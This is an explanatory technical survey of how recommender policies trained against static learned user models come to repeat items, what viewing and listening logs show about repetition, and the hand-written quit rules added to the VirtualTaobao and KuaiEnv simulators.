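# Learned user models without boredom or exit, and the repetitive recommendations they reward

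## How a policy trained on a learned user comes to repeat itself

A recommender system chooses items, such as videos, songs, products or news stories, to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse. Most learn from records of what people were shown and whether they clicked, bought or kept watching. In interactive recommendation, the system shows an item, observes the response, and repeats this until the person stops. An item shown now can change how the person responds to the next one, so many researchers treat the task as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can over a series of decisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks the next item based on the interaction so far.

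Trial and error on real people is slow, and a half-trained policy annoys them, so researchers often train the policy against a user model, a program fitted to the logs to predict how a user would respond to a recommended item. People tire of repetition and leave, but a user model that predicts only liking has neither tendency. It keeps predicting high satisfaction for the fortieth dance video in a row, so a policy can earn a high score by recommending dance videos endlessly. Such a policy exploits the user model by raising the predicted reward without raising real users' satisfaction.

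### The training loop

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, train their recommender in a loop of three steps. They first fit a user model to logged interactions, each recording a user, an item and a response. The policy then trains against that model over many simulated sessions, with no person involved. It recommends an item, the user model predicts the user's satisfaction, and the training algorithm uses that prediction as the reward. Finally, they test the trained policy on real users, or on a program that simulates them, and add up the rewards it collects. The new interactions join the logs, and the loop can start again.

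A user simulator, or environment, is a program that stands in for the user. It returns a reward for each recommendation and determines when the session ends. The simulator in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), for instance, covers both engagement with single items and dropout. A user model can fill this role during training, but the simulator that scores the finished policy is usually a separate program. In *CIRS*, it is also based on separate data. A policy can score well with the user model and badly in the environment, and the gap between the two scores reveals exploitation.

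The loop goes by several names. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) uses the term "world models" for simulated environments built from logs, and describes policies that learn by interacting with them. *EasyRL4Rec* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a code library for recommenders of this kind, offers two ways to train a policy, "Learning with a User Model" and learning directly from the logs. The paper compares the first to the method behind ChatGPT, in which a reward model fitted to people's judgements supplies the training signal for a language model. The attraction is the same in both settings. A user model can return a response to any item, including long series of items that no user ever saw, while a log records only the response to the item the user was shown.

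The policy's objective, in the usual notation, is to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the rounds t = 0, 1, …, H

where

- π is the policy, and E denotes the average over the sessions that the policy produces.
- sₜ, the state, summarises the session before round t: the user's features, the items recommended so far and the responses to them.
- aₜ, the action, is the item that the policy recommends in round t.
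- r(sₜ, aₜ), the reward, is a number that stands for the user's satisfaction with that item, such as a click, a rating, or the share of a video that the user watched.
- γ, the discount factor, is at most 1 and sets how much later rounds count.
- H is the last round. One whole session, from the first recommendation to the last, is an episode.

With γ = 1, the sum inside the brackets is the cumulative reward of a session, which equals the session's length times its average reward per round. A policy can therefore raise the cumulative reward by recommending items the user likes more or by making the session last longer. If every training session lasts a preset number of rounds, the policy can raise it only by raising the average.

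### Static interest

During training, the user model's prediction replaces the true reward. Gao and colleagues observe in *CIRS* that recommender systems usually equate satisfaction with intrinsic interest, and assume that satisfaction stays the same even after the system has overexposed the items a user loves. Under this assumption of static interest, a user's liking for an item does not depend on what came before it. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), Gao, Zhang and colleagues describe the user model in their later system, DORL, as one that learns "static interests". They build it with DeepFM, a standard recommendation network that scores a user's features against an item's. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) likewise describes extracting static preferences from logs as the field's traditional practice.

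The learned user model predicts a reward r̂(u, i) that depends only on the user u and the item i. Over a session of ten rounds, the cumulative reward is r̂(u, a₀) + r̂(u, a₁) + … + r̂(u, a₉). Each term depends only on its own action, so the policy maximizes the sum by recommending the user's top-scoring item in every round. Discounting does not change this, since it multiplies each term by a fixed number. Reinforcement learning is meant for decisions with delayed effects, but there are none when the reward is static and the session length is fixed, so solving the ten-round problem is the same as solving one one-round problem ten times.

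The policy has the information it needs to avoid repeating itself. In *CIRS*, the state contains the recently recommended items and the responses to them, so the policy could detect that it has just shown four dance videos. But it gains nothing by acting on that information, because the predicted reward for a fifth dance video is no lower than for the first.

Many systems forbid showing the same item twice. The policy then works down the user's ranking instead of staying at the top, and variety depends on what the ranking looks like. Where a user model scores one category well above the rest, the first thirty places may all belong to it. (Where several categories score nearly alike, a static model may yield a varied session by accident, so the assumption permits repetition without guaranteeing it.)

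### Satiation, boredom and exit

Three things that a static user model leaves out are easy to run together, and they enter the objective in different places.

Satiation is a fall in enjoyment after repeated exposure. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) adds satiation to a bandit problem, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options. An option's expected reward falls with each consecutive pick and climbs back towards its starting level while the program picks other options. If a user tires of dance videos, the system can therefore restore the reward from them by showing something else for a time.

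Boredom is the user's weariness with similar items. It is part of the user's state, and a simulator needs rules for what causes it and what effect it has. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024), a user becomes bored with a category when five or more of their last ten clicks fall in it. In the simulators of *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), a user who has seen a topic too often within a short memory window rates it lower by a fixed penalty. In other simulators, a bored user leaves.

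When a user exits, the session ends and the policy can earn no more reward, however good the next item would have been. Users can exit without being bored. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) works through an example with two types of user and two categories, in which a user departs as soon as she fails to click. The system does not know which type it faces. In the first round the second category has the higher expected reward, 0.394 against 0.368, so a policy that maximizes expected reward one round at a time recommends it, and keeps recommending it. The best policy recommends that category only until the seventh round and then switches to the other until the user departs. Repetition does no harm in this example, so the two policies differ only because the user might leave.

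Satiation reduces the system's reward in the rounds it affects, while exit eliminates the reward from every round that would have followed, so the two can require policies with different levels of caution.

### Dance, cooking and travel

Suppose a static user model predicts a user's satisfaction at 0.9 for a dance video, 0.7 for cooking and 0.6 for travel, and a session lasts ten rounds. A policy that recommends dance every time earns a predicted total of 10 × 0.9 = 9.0. A policy that rotates through all three topics shows dance four times and cooking and travel three times each, for a predicted total of 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6 = 7.5.

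Training easily reaches the first policy. A policy that starts by picking among the three categories at random earns an average reward of about 0.73 per round. Dance earns 0.17 more than that average, while cooking earns 0.03 less and travel 0.13 less, so the algorithm makes dance more likely. Because the predictions ignore history, dance's predicted reward stays the highest however often the policy has recommended it, and training keeps increasing its share.

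Now suppose the user leaves when a new item belongs to the same category as either of the two items before it, and the round in which the user leaves earns nothing. The dance-only policy earns 0.9 in the first round and loses the user in the second. Rotation repeats each category only every third round, so the user stays and the policy still earns 7.5. A policy that alternates dance and cooking loses the user in the third round, and its total reward falls between the other two.

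| Policy | Reward predicted by the static user model | Reward earned when the user can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Dance every round | 9.0 | 0.9 (user leaves in round 2) |
| Dance and cooking in turn | 8.0 | 1.6 (user leaves in round 3) |
| Dance, cooking and travel in turn | 7.5 | 7.5 (user stays for all ten rounds) |

The user model ranks the three policies in the reverse of their true order. Rotation, which it ranks last, is the best that any policy can do with this user. The user stays for all ten rounds only if any three consecutive items come from three different categories, which forces a rotation. A policy that loses the user earlier has at most nine rewarded rounds, worth a total of 6.6.

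The dance-only policy earns less in total only because it earns reward in fewer rounds, and the average reward per round does not show this. Over the rounds that earned something, the dance-only policy averages 0.9 and rotation averages 0.75, so an evaluation that reported only this average would still rank repetition higher.

The reversal is this large because the imaginary user is so strict. Suppose the user becomes satiated instead of leaving, so that a repeated category earns only half its usual reward. The dance-only policy then gets 0.9 + 9 × 0.45 = 4.95, which is closer to rotation than before but still well behind. The two policies break even when a repeated dance video keeps about 81 percent of its appeal, and above that level repetition is better. Whether a static user model misleads the policy therefore depends on how real users respond to repetition, which the model has no term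 for. Logs can partly show this response, and viewing and listening records indicate that satisfaction does fall.

### Why the logs do not give the gap away

Developers normally test a user model on logged responses that they held back when fitting it. A static model can easily pass this test.

One reason is that the user model may not take past recommendations as input. If it receives only a user and an item, the nine dance videos that came before cannot affect its output. Giving the model a history only partly helps. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fit a language model to short-video logs. It reads up to 150 past events and predicts whether the user will like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on the next item. Its predictions improve as the history grows from 10 events to 150, but it does not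 predict whether the user will leave. The researchers train a recommendation policy on it in a transfer to book, film and local-business reviews, where the reward is the predicted star rating. The algorithm compares eight candidate items against one fixed history, so it scores a single next recommendation, not a whole session.

The same researchers tested whether history affects the model's predictions. They took users who strongly liked some category, changed five-star ratings in their history to one star, and found that predicted interest in related items dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the model responds to recorded displeasure, but the intervention doesn't test how it responds to a long run of items that the user rated five stars. They also ran a ten-round session with the model itself as the user, in which their policy collected the most reward. They acknowledge that this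 result measures consistency with the simulator and is not firm evidence of real long-term satisfaction.

Even a model with the right inputs needs examples to learn from, and logs contain few examples of heavy repetition because earlier recommenders already limited it. The platform behind KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video viewing that Gao and colleagues use in the DORL paper, has a rule against recommending the same video twice, so repeats of single videos hardly occur in it. Repeats of a category do occur, but long runs are rare. The *CIRS* study examined 34.2 million views by 7,176 users of the video app Kuaishou over one week, and only 31,277 of those views, about 0.09 percent, were in the group where a user had reached 50 videos with the same tag within an hour. *CIRS* cites that number to show that even its smallest group is large enough for a reliable average. But a model fitted to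 the whole log gets fewer than one example in a thousand of the heavy repetition that a policy may produce most of the time once it has settled on one category. Those few examples probably also make repetition look more welcome than it is, because users who tired of a category earlier had already left.

Logs seldom record the end of a session as a response. A typical row records that a user saw an item and did something. Leaving shows up only as the absence of a next row, so someone has to decide how long a silence counts as an exit before a model can learn from it. Even then, the log doesn't show why the person left, which could be boredom or the arrival of their bus. In the DORL experiments, the researchers used a hand-written exit rule to cut the logs into sessions and trained four methods on them directly. Those methods did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the extreme difficulty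 of learning an exit mechanism from such sparse logs.

A simulator can learn to predict when users will leave. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) note that shoppers leave a product feed when it fills up with redundant or uninteresting items. Their simulator, the S-Network, takes the whole browsing sequence and the next item and predicts the user's response, the time spent, the days until the next visit, and whether the user leaves. A simulated session ends when the S-Network predicts departure. Their 17 days of access logs from an e-commerce platform contained 633,345 sessions averaging about 13 items each, so roughly one recommendation in thirteen was followed by a departure. They also gave more weight to logged sequences that resembled what the current policy would recommend, and refitted the simulator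 as the policy changed. This partly addresses the scarcity of relevant data, but weighting cannot produce a response to a sequence that the logs do not contain.

### Right about every item and wrong about the session

Making the user model more accurate on single items does not fix this fault, as the KuaiRec dataset shows. KuaiRec, also from Kuaishou, contains a table in which 1,411 users have each watched practically all of 3,327 videos. The table is 99.6 percent full, whereas ordinary recommendation logs cover a tiny fraction of the possible user-item pairs. *CIRS*, by Gao and colleagues, uses the table as the users' true interest and explicitly assumes that each user's preference is static and equal to the logged value. A user model that reproduced the entire table without error would still value ten dance videos in a row at ten times the value of one, because the table has a single number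 for each pair and does not record how a user responds to a dance video after nine others.

Suppose that in the logs for the user of the worked example, one dance recommendation in a thousand followed another within two rounds and earned nothing because the user left. A model that takes only the user and the item as input minimizes squared error by predicting the average reward over all the logged dance recommendations, which is 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991. An ordinary accuracy check would mostly test this prediction on fresh dance videos, where it is off by less than 0.001. Under the dance-only policy, every recommendation after the first is a repeat, so the prediction is off by about 0.9.

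A single item may have no correct score for its effect on whether a user leaves. Zou and colleagues tested their system on artificial users whose chance of staying depended on how varied the whole list of recommendations had been. In one version, more variety always made users more likely to stay, and in the other, a moderate amount worked best. Their policy found the right level in both. Scoring items one at a time could not have represented either kind of user, because the same video could prolong one session and end another, depending on what else had been recommended.

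Another fault in user models produces similar symptoms but needs a different remedy. When an item rarely appears in the logs, the model has little evidence about it and its prediction may be too high. A policy trained to seek high predictions will find these overestimates. Yu and colleagues call this preference overestimation. They trained one policy algorithm against several user models of film viewers, fitted with different numbers of negative examples. The models fitted with fewer negative examples had smaller prediction errors, but they also predicted higher rewards for the policy, and the true rewards were disappointingly low. Here the model is wrong about the item itself, and better data on that item or a penalty on uncertain predictions can correct the problem. In the dance example, the prediction of 0.9 is correct and well supported. A penalty on uncertainty would not remove it, and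 could well make matters worse by steering the policy away from less familiar categories.

Recommendations can also narrow across users, rather than within a single session. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a language model to recommend beauty products, using a frozen recommendation model's scores as the reward. When the frozen model ranked the catalogue itself, it put 3,407 different products in first place across the test users. The language model recommended 1,317 at the start of training and 837 at the end, while its accuracy barely changed. The researchers traced part of the decline to each product's average score over all users, which rewards the policy for recommending generally high-scoring products to everybody. Subtracting that average from the reward raised the count to 1,830. This correction varies the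 products between users, but the reward still scores only one next item at a time, so a user with a strong taste for dance could keep getting dance.

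## What viewing and listening logs show about repetition

Critics of static user models assume that people enjoy a dance video less when it follows many other dance videos. Most of the evidence cited for this comes from two log studies by Gao and colleagues. The CIRS study measures how much of each video people watch, and the DORL study, published a year later, measures whether they come back the next day. Both find that repetition is associated with worse outcomes, but neither varied the amount of repetition, so other differences between users or days could explain the pattern.

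### Watching less of each video

The CIRS study uses 34,215,294 Kuaishou views of about 3.1 million videos from 5 to 11 August 2020. Its 7,176 users averaged roughly 680 views per day each, so they were heavy users. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags. The researchers measured satisfaction by watching ratio, which is the time a user spends on a video divided by the video's length. They also used the time the user spends in the video's comments section, since people who like a video are more likely to open its comments.

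The researchers grouped the views by how many videos with the same tag the user had watched within an hour, and averaged both measures in each group. They then regrouped them by the time since the user last watched one. Satisfaction was lower when users had watched more similar videos, and when they had watched one more recently. The researchers treat this as proof that overexposure hurts satisfaction, and use it to justify a rule that makes simulated users quit when bored.

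Even the smallest groups contain tens of thousands of views, so their averages are precise, but the groups may still differ in the kind of viewing they contain. The main problem is scrolling speed. Suppose every video lasts a minute and every fifth video is comedy. A user who watches 15 seconds of each video gets through 240 in an hour, 48 of them comedy. A user who watches each video to the end gets through 60, 12 of them comedy. The faster scroller has a higher comedy count, a shorter gap between comedy videos (75 seconds against five minutes) and a lower watching ratio. Comparing these two users would reproduce both of the study's findings, even though neither is tired of comedy.

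Scrolling speed matters less for gaps of several hours, but someone who watches hundreds of videos a day and hasn't seen a common tag for seven hours has probably been away from the app. Their watching ratio could be higher on their return because they are rested, rather than because they had a break from that category.

Users who tire of a category and leave early bias the measured effect in the opposite direction, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the one in the logs. The size of the effect matters because repetition can still be the better policy when satiation is mild.

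### Coming back the next day

The DORL study uses Day-1 Retention, which is the probability that a user who has finished today's viewing or listening returns to the app tomorrow. Its researchers consider this a more convincing sign of long-term satisfaction than clicks or favourites. They compare it with the repeat rate, which is the number of viewing events in a day divided by the number of different videos or categories viewed. In their example, a user who makes 20 views of 5 different videos in 3 categories has a repeat rate of 20/5 = 4.0 for videos and 20/3 = 6.67 for categories. For music, they count tracks and artists in the same way.

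| Dataset | Period | Users | Events | Items | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand-27K (short videos) | 8 April to 8 May 2022 | 27,285 | 322,278,385 | 32,038,725 videos | 62 categories |
| LFM-1b (music, from Last.fm) | January 2013 to August 2014 | 120,322 | 1,088,161,692 | 32,291,134 tracks | 3,190,371 artists |

A raw comparison between the repeat rate and retention would mislead, because both depend on how active a user is. The KuaiRand users averaged about 380 views a day. With only 62 categories to go round, someone who watches that much has a category repeat rate of at least 6.1, however varied the feed. Active users are also more likely to return the next day. The researchers therefore split users by their number of daily views and compared retention within each group. In nearly all the groups, retention fell as the repeat rate rose. This held for videos and for music,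 and for single items as well as for categories and artists. (Kuaishou's rule against recommending a video twice means that the evidence on single items comes mostly from music.)

The split probably controls for how heavily people use the service. If some groups still mix lighter and heavier users, the heavier ones will tend to have both higher repeat rates and higher retention. That would make retention appear to rise with repeat rates, but in the data it fell.

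The repeat rate is a coarse measure of repetition, though. For users with the same number of views, it depends only on how many different categories they saw, not on the order. Thirty videos split evenly between dance, cooking and travel have a category repeat rate of 10, whether the topics alternate or come in blocks of ten. A user bored by long runs would react very differently to those two sessions. The result therefore concerns the breadth of a day's viewing rather than the spacing of similar items, which is what a rule about recent recommendations concerns.

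### What the activity split leaves open

Suppose two people each watch 100 videos a day. One joined last week, and the system knows only that she likes dance, so it fills her feed from five categories. The other has a year of history and sees videos from 25. Their repeat rates, measured in videos per category, are 20 and 4. If new users are more likely to drop an app whatever it shows them, retention will be lower among users with higher repeat rates, even if a broader feed would not have kept the newcomer.

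Time of day could have a similar effect. Someone who opens the app at breakfast, on the train and in the evening will probably see more categories than someone who watches the same number of videos in one late sitting. The first person also has a daily habit, so they are likely to return the next day. Mood is even harder to rule out, because it changes within the same person. A user who wants an hour of comedy after a bad day may stay away the next day for reasons unrelated to the comedy.

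People also narrow or broaden their own viewing and listening. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that diverse listening was strongly associated with retention, which agrees with the DORL result. But listeners whose listening became more diverse over time did so by relying less on recommendations and choosing more of their music themselves. Variety in a log may partly reflect committed listeners who would have returned anyway.

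Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, make the same objection to studies that attribute falling diversity to the recommender. They simulated film viewers with language models and told some of these viewers to look for films outside their tastes. This slowed the decline in diversity more than changing the recommendation algorithm did. Simulated viewers following instructions are weak evidence about real ones, but both log studies have the same problem separating the effects of viewers' tastes from those of the algorithm.

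Comparing each user's narrow days with the same user's broad days would remove stable differences such as taste and habit, but not mood. To remove mood too, an experimenter has to decide at random who gets more repetition. *Are You Really "Watching" Short Videos?*, an online analysis of the KuaiRand dataset, reports that Kuaishou replaced about 0.4 percent of the videos in users' feeds with randomly chosen ones. At 380 views a day, that is one or two videos, too few to change a day's repeat rate much. But they would allow a cleaner test of boredom, which is whether a random dance video does worse, relative to other random videos, when it follows a run of dance videos.

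### Experiments that changed the variety

*Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiments in this section. They tested three ways of adding variety on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users, involved more than ten million people, and ran for 3 to 13 days. Exploration gives some places to categories that the user has seen little of. Debiasing adjusts each video's score for how well its category does with all users, which removes the advantage of popular categories. Diversity optimization rewards variety within each stretch of ten videos. The system narrows millions of videos to a short list in four stages (matching, coarse ranking, fine ranking and re-ranking), and the researchers applied each method at two of them.

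In the table below, category concentration is the number of videos in a short window minus the number of different categories among them. All figures are percentage changes relative to users on the normal system.

| Method and stage | Category concentration | Likes | Comments | Average time per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, matching | −1.091 | −0.154 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| Exploration, fine ranking | −1.610 | −0.007 | +0.173 | −0.017 |
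| Debiasing, coarse ranking | −0.861 | −1.072 | −1.299 | +0.100 |
| Debiasing, fine ranking | −3.338 | +0.423 | −0.429 | +0.141 |
| Diversity optimization, fine ranking | −4.645 | +0.732 | −0.819 | +0.016 |
| Diversity optimization, re-ranking | −2.309 | +0.423 | −0.255 | +0.077 |

Repetition fell in all six tests, while time on the platform barely changed and comments mostly declined. The test with the biggest cut in repetition had one of the smallest changes in time. These results give little support to the idea that repetition was driving people away from this platform. They don't rule out that much heavier repetition, such as fifty dance videos in a row, would do so, because the tests changed concentration by less than 5 percent and started from a feed that a working recommender had already kept fairly varied.

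Return visits did rise in an experiment on Kuaishou. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a new ranking model that the platform tested on 10 percent of its traffic. Daily active users rose by 0.069 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), and the variety of what people watched also rose. The direction agrees with the DORL study, but the researchers replaced the whole ranking model, so users may have come back because the recommendations were better in some other way.

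### Repetition that pleases and novelty that tires

A high repeat rate can come from people replaying songs they love or going back to recipes they have saved. A listening log records that a track played again, whether the listener or software chose it. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a change to Pinterest's recommender that took account of such returns. In a two-month test on groups of about 12 million users, clicks that revisited content within seven days rose by 1.18 percent per user, and the number of people making them rose by 1.42 percent. A penalty on every repeat would work against these users. Such returns are less of a problem for claims about repeated categories, since a person can return to one saved recipe without wanting forty new ones in a row.

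Repeated exposure may also make users more interested in a topic. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* cites earlier work in which this happens, and its simulator combines the effect with the boredom penalty. The two effects can coexist because they act over different timescales. Someone may come to like jazz over a month of listening and still want a break from it after an hour.

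Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, argue that users also have a limit for novelty. They used four standard algorithms to generate recommendations for film viewers and music listeners from existing logs, and sorted the lists by how evenly they spread over types of content. Their main measure of benefit was the hit rate, or how often a list contained the item the user went on to choose. On the music data, as the lists became more varied, the hit rate fell steadily for one algorithm and rose then levelled off for another. The curves were flatter on the film data.

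No user in that study saw the recommendations, so nobody could have tired of them. A falling hit rate means that more varied lists were worse at predicting choices people made without seeing them, as one would expect for people with narrow tastes. The researchers also report that users with short histories reach their limit sooner, but their definition alone may produce this result. They place a user's limit at the first step up in variety that doesn't raise the hit rate. A user with few recorded choices may have no hits at either of the two lowest levels, which would put their limit at the first step. It is plausible that novelty can tire people, but this study is weak evidence for it.

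### Gradual decline, threshold or different users

Li and colleagues also studied a month of records from about 66,000 users. They divided each user's feed into stretches of ten videos, counted the categories in each stretch, and compared only stretches that the platform's model had rated as equally relevant to the user. They measured watching time relative to other videos of the same length. Users watched less when a stretch had only one or two categories, and sometimes also when variety was very high. The study was not an experiment, but comparing equally relevant stretches makes it harder than in the other log studies to attribute the whole effect to users liking some videos less.

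The average response therefore appears to decline towards the repetitive end, and possibly by a smaller amount towards the other. Each person's enjoyment could still drop abruptly. If ten users each lost interest suddenly, one after 5 similar videos, the next after 10, and so on up to 50, their average would fall in ten small steps and look like a gentle slope. The CIRS study averages over all users, so its downward trend is consistent with either gradual or abrupt declines in individuals. It does not provide a single number of similar videos at which people in general become bored.

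There is some experimental evidence that users differ. In a randomized experiment on Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that algorithmic recommendations worked better for listeners with less diverse habits. The experiment did not directly measure how many similar songs each listener would tolerate. Still, these logs don't support the assumption, built into some simulators, that every user has the same limit.

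The two main log studies also don't measure exit. A user can watch less of each video and keep scrolling, or finish a long session and stay away the next day. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment that did record when people left. Participants used a video site with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. In one condition, each video's page recommended others from the same category, and in the other it recommended videos evenly from all five. Each person experienced both conditions, with the order balanced across participants. The researchers recorded whether people moved on to another video, returned to the main feed or left the site. They interpret the results as consistent with the recommendations affecting both whether people continue to another video and how long they watch each one.

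## The quit rule added to VirtualTaobao and KuaiEnv

Gao and colleagues had no measured exit behaviour to build into a test, so they wrote a rule by hand in the CIRS paper. The simulated user leaves when a new item is too similar to recent ones. They added this rule to VirtualTaobao and KuaiEnv, two environments that otherwise returned a reward for each item and had no penalty for repetition.

### VirtualTaobao before the change

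In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator from hundreds of millions of customer records from Taobao, one of China's largest online shops, to train a search engine without experimenting on shoppers. One network generates customers and their search requests. The simulated customers learn their behaviour through adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to tell simulated interactions from logged ones, and the customers earn reward for behaviour it can't distinguish from real behaviour. The researchers fitted the platform's own ranking policy at the same time, because the logged customers had all reacted to one fixed version of the platform and the simulated ones would have to react to new versions.

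A policy trained in the simulator raised revenue on the real site by more than 2 percent compared with conventional supervised methods. But Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well with the virtual customers and badly with real ones. This is exploitation of a user model, though it doesn't involve boredom. They reduced the problem by constraining the size of the policy's output vectors.

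On each page of products, a customer in the 2018 design buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. Shi and colleagues assume that real customers remember the last few pages, but their simulated customer receives only its own features, the search engine's current action and the page number, so it has no record of what earlier pages contained. Later descriptions disagree about how much these customers change. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2022) lists 11 static attributes, such as age and gender, and three dynamic ones that represent changing interests. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that recommendations have no effect on what the customer does next. Neither description mentions a response to similar items.

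In the version that Gao and colleagues used, a customer is a vector of 88 zeros and ones, and a recommendation is a vector of 27 numbers between 0 and 1. The reward is a whole number from 0 to 10. The environment predicts the length of the session in advance, so the policy's recommendations can't make a customer leave sooner or stay longer. Gao and colleagues call this mechanism naive and replace it.

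### A full table of static interest

KuaiEnv takes its rewards from KuaiRec, a nearly complete table of 1,411 users' responses to 3,327 Kuaishou videos. To build the table, Gao, Li and colleagues (*KuaiRec*, 2022) selected users and videos whose viewing records already overlapped heavily. They then spent 15 days filling in the gaps by changing the platform's recommendation rule so that each user's feed included the videos that user had missed. A few entries are still missing because some users had blocked certain video authors.

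The reward in KuaiEnv is the watching ratio from the table. It can exceed 1 because people replay videos, and the KuaiRec researchers count a video as a clear success only if the user's total viewing time was more than twice its length. The user model learns from a separate, sparser table of 7,176 users and 10,728 videos that shares no entries with the full one, so a policy can't score well by memorising the test data.

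Ordinary logs often lack the user's response to a video that a policy under test recommends, so the evaluator has to guess it. A full table contains that response. The KuaiRec researchers measured the effect of such gaps by hiding parts of the table and comparing several conversational recommenders on what remained. The ranking of the methods changed with the share of entries kept, even when the researchers hid entries at random, and filling the gaps with predictions only partly corrected the ranking. Researchers still use the table as ground truth, as in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026).

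But even a full table records only static interest. Recording how every user responds to every video after each possible preceding video would take about 15.6 billion entries, and would cover only one step of history. Nobody could collect them all, because a person can watch a video for the first time only once. Some boredom may also already be recorded in the table as low interest. For example, a user might have watched little of a dance video because it followed a long run of other dance videos. KuaiEnv would then return the same low reward whenever a policy recommended that video to that user.

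### "Feel bored then quit"

The two environments need different measures of similarity, because KuaiRec's videos carry category tags and VirtualTaobao's items are only vectors. Before each new item earns its reward, the environment compares it with the N most recent recommendations. Gao and colleagues state the two conditions as follows:

- In VirtualTaobao, the user leaves if the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the new item and any of the last N items is lower than a threshold, d_Q.
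- In KuaiEnv, the user leaves if more than n_Q of the last N videos share at least one tag with the new video.

The item that triggers the exit gets no reward, and the session ends. Every other item gets its full reward. The main tests use N = 5 and d_Q = 3.0 for VirtualTaobao, with at most 50 rounds, and N = 1 and n_Q = 1 for KuaiEnv, with at most 100 rounds.

The short VirtualTaobao session below uses invented rewards and, for simplicity, items whose 27 coordinates are each 0 or 1. The distance between two items is then the square root of the number of coordinates in which they differ, so a new item must differ from each of the last five in at least 9 coordinates.

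| Round | Item | Closest recent item | Coordinates that differ | Distance | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | – | – | stays | 6 |
| 2 | B | A | 9 | 3.0 | stays | 5 |
| 3 | C | A | 9 | 3.0 | stays | 7 |
| 4 | D | A | 4 | 2.0 | leaves | 0 |

The session earns 18. Item D is far enough from B and C but too close to A, and one close match ends the session. If the policy had recommended other acceptable items in rounds 4 to 6 and D in round 7, the environment would have compared D only with the items from rounds 2 to 6. A would have been outside that window, so its similarity to D would not have ended the session.

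In KuaiEnv, with N = 1, only the previous video counts. The published wording of the threshold causes a problem, so the next table traces four videos under two readings of it.

| Round | Tags | Watching ratio | Does the previous video share a tag? | If one match is enough | If it takes more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dance | 0.9 | – | stays | stays |
| 2 | Food | 0.6 | no | stays | stays |
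| 3 | Dance, Travel | 1.1 | no | stays | stays |
| 4 | Travel | 1.4 | yes | leaves | stays |

If one match is enough to end the session, the total is 2.6. The travel video in round 4, which this user would have enjoyed most, adds nothing to that total. The dance video in round 3 doesn't end the session because a food video separates it from the first dance video.

### A threshold that nothing can exceed

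Taken literally, the published rule for KuaiEnv never ends a session at the published settings, because it requires more than one matching video in a window that holds only one. Every policy would keep its user for all 100 rounds, even one that recommended the same video each time.

The results rule this out. Gao and colleagues report that users quit early under several methods in KuaiEnv, and that CIRS reached the full 100 rounds only after about 160 rounds of training. The environment must have ended sessions on a single match, so the condition was probably "at least n_Q" rather than "more than n_Q". Anyone who rebuilds the test from the paper's wording and the files in *Datasets and environments for CIRS (TOIS 23)* (2024) should check the condition first, because the literal version does not penalize repetition.

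The DORL paper has similar wording but avoids the problem in its main test. There, Gao and colleagues end the session when the policy has recommended more than M items of the same category in the previous N rounds. They set M = 0 and N = 4, so the user leaves if any of the last four videos shares a category with the new one. They also forbid showing the same video twice in a session and cap sessions at 30 rounds.

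The same problem appears when they test how results depend on the window size, where they report fixing M at 10 while varying N from 1 upwards. More than ten matches can't fit into a window of ten videos or fewer, so all such windows should give identical results. Yet they report that other methods beat DORL at N = 1 and that DORL wins once N is above 3. The most likely explanation is that 10 is a misprint for 0, which would make this test consistent with the main one.

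### How strict the rule is

The threshold in VirtualTaobao requires much more than avoiding repetition. With 27 coordinates between 0 and 1, no two items can be more than about 5.2 apart. If items were spread evenly over that space, two random ones would typically be about 2.1 apart, and almost no pair would reach the threshold of 3.0. The user would therefore leave over items that are no more alike than random ones. To keep this user, a policy has to make each item unusually different from all of the previous five. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that even random recommendations did not produce longer sessions in VirtualTaobao. They attribute it to the high dimension of the space, in which random points all lie at similar distances from each other.

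For a version of the test with at most ten rounds, Gao and colleagues lowered d_Q to 1.0. At that level, the user accepts nearly any two unrelated items and leaves only over close matches. They also tried 5.0, at which the user leaves by the third round under any policy, because no three points in the space are all at least 5.0 apart. In each coordinate, the squared differences between three points add up to at most 2, which makes 54 over 27 coordinates, and three distances of 5.0 would need 75. The paper describes users at the strict end as "extremely picky", which understates the 5.0 setting, where no policy can satisfy them.

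This assumes that the coordinates run from 0 to 1. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the range as −1 to 1, which would double the distances and make 3.0 fairly lenient. How readily a simulated shopper quits thus depends on how the items are scaled, and a threshold from one version of the environment means little in another.

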